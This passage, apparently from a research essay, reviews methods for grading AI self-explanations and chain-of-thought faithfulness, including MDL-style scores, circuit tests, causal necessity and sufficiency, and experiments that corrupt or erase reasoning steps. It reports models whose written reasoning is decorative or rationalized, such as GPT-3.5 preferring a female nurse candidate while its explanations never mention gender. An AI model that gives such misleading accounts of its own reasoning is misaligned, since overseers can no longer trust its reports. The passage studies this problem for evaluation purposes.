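The added clause makes the data eight times as probable, which raises hv by 3 bits, but its length lowers hv by 8. The needed clause improves the fit by 12 bits and is only 6 bits long, so cutting it is a mistake. The idle clause is also 6 bits long but doesn't improve the fit. Cutting it raises hv from −50 to −44, so the original was padded and not at a local maximum. If the clauses contribute independently, the shortened version is stable, because adding the 8-bit clause would give −49 and cutting the needed clause would give −50.

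This is clearly better than telling graders to look out for padding, because it assigns each clause a penalty and gives a reason for cutting it. But it has several problems as a definition of "hard to vary".

Being a local maximum is a yes-or-no property. The shortened explanation passes with −44, but an explanation with −500 would also pass if no small edit improved it. The value of hv measures how good the explanation is overall, not how much worse small edits would make it. A grader could instead use the gap between an explanation and its best neighbour, which is 5 bits for the shortened version, at least among the edits considered here.

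Ties are a harder problem. "Demeter did it" and "Zeus did it" are about equally long and fit the seasons equally well. If a local maximum only has to be as good as its neighbours, the myth can pass, even though Deutsch's complaint was that the gods can be swapped. If it has to be strictly better than its neighbours, hardly anything passes, because we can replace "tilted" with "slanted" in the true explanation of the seasons and lose nothing. To get both cases right, a grader has to know which changes alter the meaning, and neither term of the formula contains that information.

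The answer also depends on the language in which we count. Turning Persephone's release into an escape is a single edit in a language that has one symbol for each event. In English it takes many keystrokes, and most of the steps in between are gibberish. The language also affects length. If it has no short word for what the needed clause describes, the clause might take 14 bits to state instead of 6. The full explanation would then be 38 bits long and score −58. Without the clause it would still score −56, so we should cut the clause, even though it explains just as much as before. Kolmogorov complexity reduces this problem only for long explanations. Changing the programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed 30 bits.

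The formula is also similar to an older one. With its sign reversed, hv becomes k(E) − log Acc(E), the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to state the data with its help. Statisticians who follow the principle of minimum description length choose the model that makes this total smallest, and hv adds only the word "local". The principle is a version of Occam's razor, and Deutsch rejects the razor's rule that we should prefer simpler explanations. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, hv can also be read as the logarithm of the prior times the theory's fit, and Deutsch would reject that too.

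Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use minimum description length explicitly in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which Ayonrinde co-wrote. They accept that the complexity of an explanation is subjective and depends on the goals, prior knowledge and abilities of whoever is interpreting the model. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it, rather than using a sum in which brevity can compensate for error. If we required a log accuracy of at least −25 in the example, we would keep the needed clause whether it took 6 bits or 14. This seems better for grading, because a false explanation shouldn't be able to beat a true one by being shorter, although somebody still has to choose the threshold.

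### Known data and new data

The most serious problem is that the formula doesn't match the text around it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that modifying a good explanation should reduce its success with new data, after allowing for complexity. But Acc(E) is the fit to data that the explainer already had. They call the probability that an explanation gives to later data its fruitfulness, and hv doesn't include it.

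Before anyone visits Australia, adding the claim that Demeter drives the warmth to the south makes the Greek myth some bits longer without improving its fit, so the edit doesn't raise hv. Once a traveller reports that the seasons are reversed there, the original myth fits the data badly, and adding the claim raises hv by a large amount. The formula now correctly marks the original as easy to vary. But the patched myth fits everything known so far and may well be at a local maximum of hv. Deutsch objected that the myth would have been just as easy to patch whatever the traveller had reported, and a formula that holds the data fixed can't measure that.

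Schindler's work suggests a separate test for patches, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn into a measure of ad-hocness. If H is a hypothesis that someone adds to save an explanation E, and B is background knowledge, then

Adhoc = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

A higher value is worse, because neither the explanation nor our background knowledge should count against the addition. But the difference can never be larger than P(H), so an addition that was absurd to begin with always scores close to zero. An addition that has nothing to do with the explanation or the background knowledge scores exactly zero, even though people usually call such additions ad hoc.

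A self-explanation of one answer also has hardly any data to fit. If the only data point is that Claude answered 95, the carrying story and the account with two parallel routes both make that answer certain. Each has a log accuracy of 0, so the shorter one scores higher. "Claude remembered that the sum is 95" is shorter still and scores higher than both. The true account can score highest only if the data include something like Anthropic's experiment on the last-digit signals. So hv can summarize evidence about a model, but it gives a grader who has only the text little more than a preference for brevity.

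### Measuring how much an explanation can vary

Elton suggests measures that are closer to Deutsch's idea in some respects. One, for changes that leave an explanation's predictions the same, is the size of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data equally well. This deals with hv's problem with ties, because a myth with a thousand equally good variants gets a worse score than a theory with three. However, Elton knows of no easy way to calculate the size of the set for a neural network.

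Elton measures how much an explanation must change to fit new data using relative Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that turns the existing model into one that reproduces the new data. Unlike Occam's razor, this measure doesn't depend on the length of the original model. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Elton suggests settling for an approximate fit and searching for the smallest change that achieves it.

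Elton considers an explanation better if it needs less change to fit new data. This is right for data that the world produces. The theory of the tilted axis needed no change when people learned about the southern seasons, but the myth did. Deutsch also admires the theory because no small change could have saved it if both hemispheres had had summer at the same time. A good explanation should need little change to fit what happens and a lot of change to fit what doesn't. Elton considers only new data that physical processes generate, so the criterion covers the first requirement but not the second.

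In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) apply Deutsch's phrase to training neural networks. Their "explanations" are a network's internal settings, and their goal is for the network to learn patterns that hold in every source of data. They compare this to learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books, one with the solutions marked in red arrows and the other with handwritten notes. A student could memorize both sets of markings, but only learning chess would help with a third book. Their method adjusts a setting only when enough of the sources would move it in the same direction. Networks trained this way generalized better on an artificial task and in a video game. The researchers did not grade explanations, so their results support using the principle to train models but don't show whether it works for grading.

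### How four methods fared

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't calculate hv for any explanation either. They rate four interpretability methods by judgement, using a rubric with three levels for each virtue. The top level for hard-to-varyness goes to methods that check whether small modifications would seriously damage an explanation's performance and whether every part is "essential and load-bearing". This is a sensible check, but it differs from requiring a local maximum of hv.

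Clustering puts similar inputs or internal states into groups and uses a typical member to predict what the model will do with the rest. The researchers find it falsifiable and as simple as needed, since the number of groups is adjustable. But it gives no causal account of how the model works, and it may fail on unusual cases.

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These explanations are falsifiable, and researchers test them on new data, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that they are hard to vary. Some features hardly affect what the model does, so researchers could change them freely, and they can always enlarge the dictionary without giving a clear reason. Measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of active features helps with this problem.

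Compact proofs do better on more of the virtues. This method turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy on some task is at least a certain figure. Running the model on every possible input always provides such a proof, but it takes enormous computation. An explanation that captures the real mechanism allows shortcuts, so the proof takes less computation to check while the guaranteed figure stays close to the model's actual accuracy. A false explanation generally gives no useful guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this method as a gold standard, but report that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

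They also rate a complete record of everything a network computes on a given input. They consider it accurate, precise, causal and falsifiable, but not simple, fruitful or hard to vary, the three virtues they think matter most. They say it isn't hard to vary because small changes to single parts of the network typically don't affect its performance. This is a reasonable judgement about explanations, since nobody would learn much from billions of numbers. But it means that the most faithful possible account of a model's computation scores poorly on explanatory virtue, so these scores can't be used to measure faithfulness.

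### Circuits and spare parts

The remaining method looks for circuits, which are parts of the network that are supposed to do a particular job. Researchers test a circuit by removing components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations are falsifiable and do well on faithfulness, but rarely connect one circuit with another or appeal to general laws.

Researchers have a condition for circuits that comes very close to requiring every component to be necessary. Let C be the circuit and let F measure how well it does its job. The circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K of other components such that

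|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. In other words, there has to be some situation in which removing v makes a difference, possibly after other components have gone. A companion condition, completeness, applies to the whole model M. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K from C should leave about the same performance as removing K from M.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example that shows why we mention K. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals the input. A circuit that contains only A reproduces the model's output perfectly, and so does a circuit that contains only B. These two circuits tie for the fewest parts, and because A and B are interchangeable, no impartial preference for simplicity can choose between them.

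If the data consist only of inputs and outputs, hv ranks an account that mentions only A above one that mentions both parts, because the second is longer and fits no better. This is worse than a tie, since B exists and works. A clause may be idle because the explainer added something irrelevant, or because the explainer truthfully reported a spare part in the system. Cutting the clause raises hv by the same amount in both cases.

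The two conditions for circuits handle this correctly. Removing A from the full circuit changes nothing, but removing it once B is gone destroys the output, so A passes the minimality test. B passes for the same reason. A circuit that contains only A fails the completeness test, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still works without A. Only the circuit with both parts satisfies both conditions. *Dead Salmons* reaches the same conclusion with a different experiment. If we force A to be 1 while the input is 0, the output is 1, which an account that mentions only B can't predict.

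Larger networks may have many more spare parts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will reveal them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow the options to one. These were toy networks, but a larger one they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

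### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency for causes in general in 1999, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still treats these definitions as the standard ones. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set them out for a cause X and an outcome Y that each either occur or don't. The probability of necessity is

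PN = P(Y would not have occurred without X | X and Y both occurred)

and the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y would have occurred with X | neither X nor Y occurred).

A third quantity is the probability that Y would respond both ways, occurring with X and not occurring without it.

In medicine these numbers are hard to obtain, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show how far ordinary data can go. If a disease affects 3% of exposed people and 1% of unexposed people, and nothing else distinguishes the groups, the probability that an exposed patient's disease needed the exposure is at least 2/3. Graders of AI models are in a better position, since they can change one factor in the input and run the same model again. (A language model may give different answers to the same input, so they may need to run it many times.)

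Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a sufficient income and no past default, or if the applicant has a guarantor:

approve if (income AND no default) OR guarantor

Suppose an applicant has the income, the clean record and the guarantor, and the program approves the loan. If we remove either the income or the clean record, the guarantor is still enough for approval. If we remove the guarantor, the income and the clean record are enough together. Removing any one factor doesn't change the decision, so each has a necessity of 0.

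The guarantor is enough to guarantee approval whatever the other facts are, and so are income and a clean record together. Income alone isn't enough, but it is a needed part of one sufficient set, which Mackie calls an INUS condition. Once the guarantor is removed, income has a necessity of 1, because removing it too leads to a rejection. The comparison below also includes the applicant's shoe size, which the program ignores.

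| Factor | Necessity with all three present | Necessity with the guarantor gone | Enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | No |
| No default | 0 | 1 | No |
| Guarantor | 0 | – | Yes |
| Shoe size | 0 | 0 | No |

In cases of overdetermination, two or more causes are each enough for the outcome. Removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged, so each scores 0, as an irrelevant factor would. A grader who removes one factor at a time would therefore give the same mark to "because of the guarantor", which names a sufficient cause, and "because of the shoe size", which names an irrelevant factor.

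"Enough by itself" is also a stronger requirement than Pearl's sufficiency, which is measured only over cases where the factor and the outcome are both absent. If the eight combinations of the three factors are equally common among applicants, half of the rejected applicants who lack the income have a clean record and would get the loan if they had the income. Income therefore has a Pearl sufficiency of 1/2, although it never secures a loan by itself. (A different mix of applicants would give a different figure.) In the same population, three quarters of applicants with a guarantor would have failed without one, so the guarantor's necessity is 3/4 when averaged over those applicants, but 0 for our applicant.

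In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) make the choice of question explicit by requiring a context, which is a probability distribution over the cases that count, before either quantity can be calculated. The context might be all applicants, only applicants like this one, or applicants whose income has been fixed above $50,000. They define necessity differently from Pearl, as the share of cases with the outcome in which the factor is present, and compare it to recall, a standard measure of how many of the relevant cases a search finds. If half of all successful applicants have large feet, then large feet have a necessity of 1/2 by this definition and 0 by Pearl's, so readers need to know which definition a necessity score uses.

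The score can also account for backups. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close a factor was to being decisive. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies it to groups of agents. In its simplest form, it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the factor made the difference. Income, clean record and guarantor each get 1/2 because each needs one other change, and shoe size gets 0. This separates the relevant factors from the irrelevant one, which plain removal couldn't do. It doesn't show that the guarantor was enough alone and the income wasn't, so a test of sufficiency is still needed.

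Graders therefore have to report a necessity score together with what else was present when they removed the factor. They should also choose this context before seeing the results, because a grader who can search every combination will often find one in which a favoured factor matters. Self-explanations rarely mention a context. If the bank's program gave the guarantor as its reason for approving the loan, the explanation would be true if it meant that the guarantor was enough for approval, but false if it meant that the bank would have refused the loan without the guarantor.

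## Experiments that remove or change reasoning steps

Anyone who can send text to a model can remove a sentence from its chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which used four kinds of edit. They cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer immediately. They used another language model to insert a mistake into one of the steps. They paraphrased the reasoning to test whether its exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. They also replaced it with meaningless filler to test whether the model benefited only from having more text to compute over.

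If a model's answer changes after an edit to its reasoning, something about the text mattered. Several researchers call the reasoning "decorative", or for show, if the answer stays the same, but the model may still have used it. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports that in roughly a fifth of trials across eleven leading models, the models kept their answers after an error was inserted into a step, even though they could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. This suggests that they had taken in the error, but they might have detected it and worked around it, or reached the same answer from the other steps.

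### Deleting one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) introduces its experiment with the case of a 61-year-old man who, two weeks after a cardiac catheterization, has mottled skin on his feet, a kidney injury, and too many eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) in his blood. A model lists these findings and diagnoses cholesterol embolization. Across 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time, so deleting the line about eosinophils would be very unlikely to change this diagnosis. But a doctor might not change the diagnosis without that line either, since the other findings point to the same condition.

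Basu and Chakraborty tested sixteen models on up to six tasks. They deleted each sentence in turn, and called the share of deletions that changed the answer the necessity of the steps. They also gave the model each sentence without the others, and called the share that brought back the original answer their sufficiency. Their overall score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A six-step chain scores 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28, if deleting either of two steps changes the answer and one step is enough on its own to produce the answer.

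They then compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted the results into three patterns. In "genuine reasoning", written reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and more than 20% of the steps are necessary. For Nemotron-Ultra on school mathematics, accuracy rose by 43 points and 89% of the steps were necessary. In "scaffolding", the reasoning helps but the individual steps are interchangeable. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose from 2% to 96% with written reasoning, but deleting a step changed its answer only 1% of the time. In "decoration", neither the reasoning nor its individual steps make much difference, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

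Necessity differed sharply between two kinds of DeepSeek model. V3.2 scored 11% on the reviews and 4% on mathematics, while two models labelled R1 scored 36–40% on the reviews and 91–93% on mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on both tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models learn to use their reasoning steps when developers train them to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes.

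There is good reason to doubt this, because the R1 models in the experiment were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. They differ from V3.2 in size and origin as well as training, and they learned by imitating R1 rather than through reinforcement learning of their own.

Some of the figures are also hard to believe. When o4-mini saw a film review together with one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have repeated it about half the time, and the model could also see the review. The most likely explanation is that most of these trials produced no readable answer, which the necessity formula would count as a changed answer unless someone filtered it out. Basu and Chakraborty had a similar problem on a news-classification task, where a fault in the program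 that extracted answers gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%. After they fixed it, the figure was 3.5%. Kimi's results without reasoning look suspicious for the same reason. It got 3% of the reviews right, and 0% with more carefully formatted prompts, when guessing would have got about half right.

The low scores are more believable, but they don't show that the models didn't use the steps. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if a model had *k* independent routes to the answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on the reviews would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. But this inequality makes 1,000 the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. If each route is sufficient by itself, two are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as with the loan applicant who had both a guarantor and a good income. The models always had a second route here,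 because the prompt for each deletion test included the review.

Another of their experiments is more informative because it varies the redundancy. They wrote artificial reviews with either one telling word or several conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, necessity was 3–18% on the one-word reviews and 28–35% on the conflicting ones. These models may use their steps more than deletion usually reveals, and the effect appears when the steps conflict. Another possible explanation is that deleting a step changes the answer more easily when the evidence is nearly balanced.

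### Steps that back each other up

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a score to catch steps that simple deletion misses. For example, suppose a model must find the distance between the centres of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The circles' radii are R = 65/8 and r = 4. By Euler's formula, the squared distance is R(R − 2r), so the distance is √65/8. This solution needs both the radii and the formula, so corrupting either should make the answer wrong. But if the model then checks the result with coordinates, the formula and the check become alternatives, and corrupting one still leaves the other to give √65/8.

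To detect both kinds of step, Zhao and colleagues make small changes to the numbers in a step *s*, giving *s′*, and separately to all the steps before it, *C*, giving *C′*. After each combination they make the model answer immediately and record the probability of *y*, the answer it gave after its complete reasoning. The True Thinking Score is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

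The following invented probabilities illustrate how the score behaves. In each cell, the first number is the probability of *y* with the step intact, and the second is the probability with the step altered.

| Kind of step | Earlier steps intact | Earlier steps altered | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together with the others | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Backup for the others | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3 |
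| Idle | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| States the answer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 |

This score improves on an ordinary deletion test by separating the backup step from the idle one. But Zhao and colleagues found very low scores. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the mean was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

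The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because a step that matters only in combination with the others can't score above 0.5, even if it is indispensable, and neither can a pure backup. To score above 0.7, a step has to matter a good deal in both conditions, which a sentence that simply announces the answer is likely to do. The score also underrates early steps. Near the start of a long solution, the model can't yet reach its final answer whether the step is right or wrong, so even an essential step will score close to zero. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

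The results on self-checking are harder to explain away. Reasoning models often write something like "Wait, let me re-evaluate" and recheck their work. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the numbers before such passages but left the passages correct. The model sometimes ignored its own correct check and gave the wrong answer. About 12% of self-checking steps scored below 0.005 for the Qwen model, and 21% for a small Nemotron model. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity in a direction typical of high-scoring steps, it recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of the cases where it had ignored a correct check. The model was therefore able to use checks that it had been ignoring.

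Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came to a different conclusion about late steps. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and measure the model's margin, which is how far its internal score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage by which the margin falls:

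NLDD = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

A fall in the margin from 8 to 2 gives an NLDD of 75. They first divide the margins by the typical spread of the model's scores so that models can be compared. On school mathematics, with 100 problems per model, two of the three models had an average NLDD of about 96, and the third averaged 61.

Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, a point they call the reasoning horizon, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. But their own results vary more than this. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in the mathematics problems, and in a set of logic puzzles it came at the last of 16 steps for two of the models, so there was no decline. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting everything after the corrupted step makes a small effect ambiguous. The model may not rely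 on that step, or the steps before it may already have been enough.

The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues concerns only the last few steps, because a peak three quarters of the way through is still late. Corrupting the last steps may do little if they repeat a result already stated, even though they could have supplied the answer had the earlier steps been wrong.

The third model, Gemma-2-9B, had an NLDD of −52 on the logic puzzles while getting 99% of them right. Corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning was a rationalization, disconnected from the answer. But a change that large shows that the text was influencing the model, though in an unhelpful direction. Zhao and colleagues use absolute values so that they count this kind of influence too.

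### Edited reasoning is unnatural

In most of these experiments, the model has to continue from text it didn't write and probably never would have. This matters if a model treats suspicious text differently from its own, and *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) presents good evidence that one model does.

Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers with the reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning is 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They would change the second addition to 611 + 30 and check whether the model wrote 641. If it still wrote 541, the usual conclusion would be that it wasn't using the written number. Across all the steps tested, the model's next output followed the edit only 39.3% of the time on average, and only 21.1% of the time for this second addition.

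Kang and colleagues then repeated the test while controlling the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. They recorded attention patterns from unedited problems and forced the model to use them on the edited ones. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from other edited problems, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention patterns doesn't by itself explain the result. The natural interpretation is that the model normally takes the number from the written step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong, so the edit removes the dependence it was supposed to measure. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the experiment covered only one model doing simple sums, but it shows that a null result can be an artefact of the experiment.

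Models also correct errors openly if they can keep reasoning. Kang and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For example, after an edit put 500 where the model needed to add 175 to 252, it continued "252 + 500 − 325", which gives the correct total of 427. A test that checks only whether the final answer changed would count both kinds of correction as unfaithful, although the silent one looks like rationalization and the explicit one suggests the opposite.

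*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for arithmetic under controlled conditions. The models hadn't worked out the answer by the time they had read the problem. They computed the intermediate results while writing the chain, and Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the internal computation. This agrees with what Kang and colleagues found when they froze the attention patterns. However, this kind of faithfulness concerns which results the model computes and when, and is little evidence of how it computes each one. A model could write 36 + 59 = 95 in the middle of a longer calculation and use the 95 in the next line, but get the 95 from two parallel routes instead of by carrying.

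One way around the unnatural-text problem is to let the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, go back to the point just before a sentence S, have the model write a different sentence T and everything after it, and repeat this 100 times. They compare the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that keep S. The importance of S is

D( p(answer | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

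where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They ignore replacements that mean much the same as the original, since swapping a sentence for its paraphrase reveals nothing about its content.

In one of Bogdan and colleagues' problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by reasoning that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20. This is wrong, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and leading zeros don't count. In sentence 13 the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and eventually the right answer, 19. When they resampled from each sentence, the model's expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer missed this rise, because the model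 hadn't yet done the conversion at that point.

In 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, resampling ranked sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea as most important. Forcing immediate answers ranked calculations highest instead. These results are compatible because resampling gives little credit to a multiplication that the model would carry out whatever it had written just before, although the answer may depend on it completely. Resampling therefore finds the steps that change the direction of a solution, but a proof also has essential steps that don't change its direction. Bogdan and colleagues say that they haven't fully dealt with overdetermination or examined how error correction affects the results.

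### Erasing what a step says

Deleting a sentence such as "whales are mammals" from a model's written reasoning doesn't stop the model from using that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model itself. They adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in training, until the content of one reasoning step becomes less probable. Then they ask the question again, without letting the model write out its reasoning, and count the chain as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer.

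On four sets of multiple-choice questions, this happened for between 22% and 71% of chains, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the figure was higher than for the older test, which inserts a mistake into the text. Tutek and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound, because the erasure may have failed or the model may have had another line of reasoning.

The reported rate of faithful chains could also be too high. Erasing a step changed between 0.5% and 5% of a model's answers to unrelated questions from the same set. Each chain has about five steps, and the method tries erasing each one, so a chain has about five chances to be counted as faithful by accident. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, erasing a step changed 4.3% of unrelated answers. If accidents were independent, the chance of at least one in five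 attempts would be 1 − 0.957⁵, or about 20%, and the reported rate of faithful chains was 31%. For the 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, accidents would account for about 18% against a reported 69%, so the method clearly detects more than accidents in that case.

A positive result in the experiment by Tutek and colleagues shows that the information in a reasoning step, wherever the model stores it, supports the answer. It doesn't show that the model relies on the written text. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, and then measured the answer without one, so the model didn't need to write the step down. This kind of evidence may be closer to what we want for a self-explanation written after the answer, since nobody supposes that the model read the explanation before answering.

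### Changing a premise

Deutsch's criterion concerns what happens when we vary a detail of an explanation, but most of the experiments so far only damage one. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) comes closest to varying a detail properly. It uses logic puzzles about imaginary creatures, in which the model reasons step by step from premises such as "Rex is a bunpus" and "bunpuses are belnuses". Nakamura replaces one invented word with a new one, has the model solve the altered puzzle from scratch, and checks which steps now have a different conclusion. If "belnus" becomes "zqbelnus", the step "Rex is a belnus" should become "Rex is a zqbelnus", and steps that don't depend on the changed premise should stay the same.

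Because the model writes all of the new reasoning itself, there is no planted error for it to detect. Predicting which step should change is also more demanding than predicting only that the answer will change. Nakamura could check the results against the known correct proofs. On 50 puzzles with GPT-4o, 79% of the dependencies that the test reported were in the proof, and the test found 82% of the proof's dependencies. The corresponding figures for a method based only on whether repeated attempts agreed were 23% and 72%.

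The test missed all of these dependencies for the same reason. Suppose we rename "bunpus" to "zqbunpus" everywhere. Rex is now a zqbunpus and zqbunpuses are belnuses, so Rex is still a belnus. Because the conclusion is the same, the test marks the step as insensitive to the premise that Rex is a bunpus, although the step needs that premise. Nakamura reports that 66% of the puzzles GPT-4o solved correctly showed "right answer, wrong reasoning" by this standard, but also that every one of these cases came from this blind spot. The 66% therefore reflects the test's blind spot rather than GPT-4o's reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same count was 49 of 50 puzzles. Renaming the word in only one premise breaks the chain and catches many of the missed cases, but also raises more false alarms.

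The result therefore depends on which variations the grader chooses, as Elton's point about "hard to vary" implies. Choosing them was manageable here because each puzzle came with a complete proof in a simple artificial language. An explanation of a loan decision has no such proof, and replacing one idea without disturbing others is much harder in ordinary language. The test also changes the question rather than the written reasoning, so it shows that a step depends on a premise but not that the model used the step to get its answer.

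### A cause isn't always a reason

Even a perfect experiment that removes or changes reasoning steps would measure only whether they are necessary to the answer. "Wait, let me check that" can be the most influential sentence in a solution, but it isn't a premise. A false step can also be influential. For example, an experimenter might change a digit in a model's written steps as it adds 252 and 175. If the model carries the error to the end, the steps score as fully necessary, but if it corrects the error, they score as unnecessary. A grade based only on changed answers would therefore be higher for a model that can't catch mistakes.

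Basu and Chakraborty's data offer weak evidence of this. They showed models their own reasoning with a wrong final answer attached and asked whether the models agreed. Models whose steps scored as more necessary tended to accept the wrong answer more often. With 11 models, the correlation of 0.53 could easily be due to chance, and the doubts about the scores also apply here.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses causal probabilities of sufficiency and necessity to determine which steps are logically sufficient or necessary. This doesn't separate steps that are necessary for the answer from steps that are necessary for the explanation. In a small study by Tutek and colleagues, people rated how well 100 reasoning steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing those steps. Because the ratings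 and the erasures measured different things, we can't tell from the correlation whether people misjudged what was going on inside the model or judged the argument well.

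## Experiments that test the factors an explanation names

An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so deleting sentences from the explanation wouldn't show what the answer depended on. But these explanations usually name facts in the question, and an experimenter can change those facts and ask again. The model then answers an ordinary question instead of continuing from an edited version of its own reasoning.

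For one example in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, so that the woman was 54 and the man 26, the model still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' ages, skills and personalities, but never their gender.

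Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it names a factor that didn't. The nurse explanations were incomplete. They were also unsound if changing the ages or the skills would not have changed the answers.

### Three factors for each answer

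Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran this kind of test on two tasks. In the first, models matched 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 facts about each client, such as age, assets and financial goals. In the second, the models rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity or requests for illegal advice. After each answer, the model had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most, chosen from a fixed list. The paper's count of eight models includes GPT-5.4 four times, with different amounts of reasoning, along with three Claude models and one Gemini model.

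If M is the model, x is the input and y = M(x) is the original answer, the necessity and sufficiency of a factor f are

PN(f) = share of trials in which M(x₋f) ≠ y

PS(f) = share of trials in which M(x₊f) = y

where x₋f is the input with only f changed, and x₊f keeps f but removes the other changeable information. Each share comes from at most three trials. Any different advisor or risk score counts as a change, even a move from 4 to 5. These formulas adapt Pearl's probabilities, but PS is closer to "enough by itself" than to Pearl's sufficiency, because it strips the other factors away.

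| | Advisors | Risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
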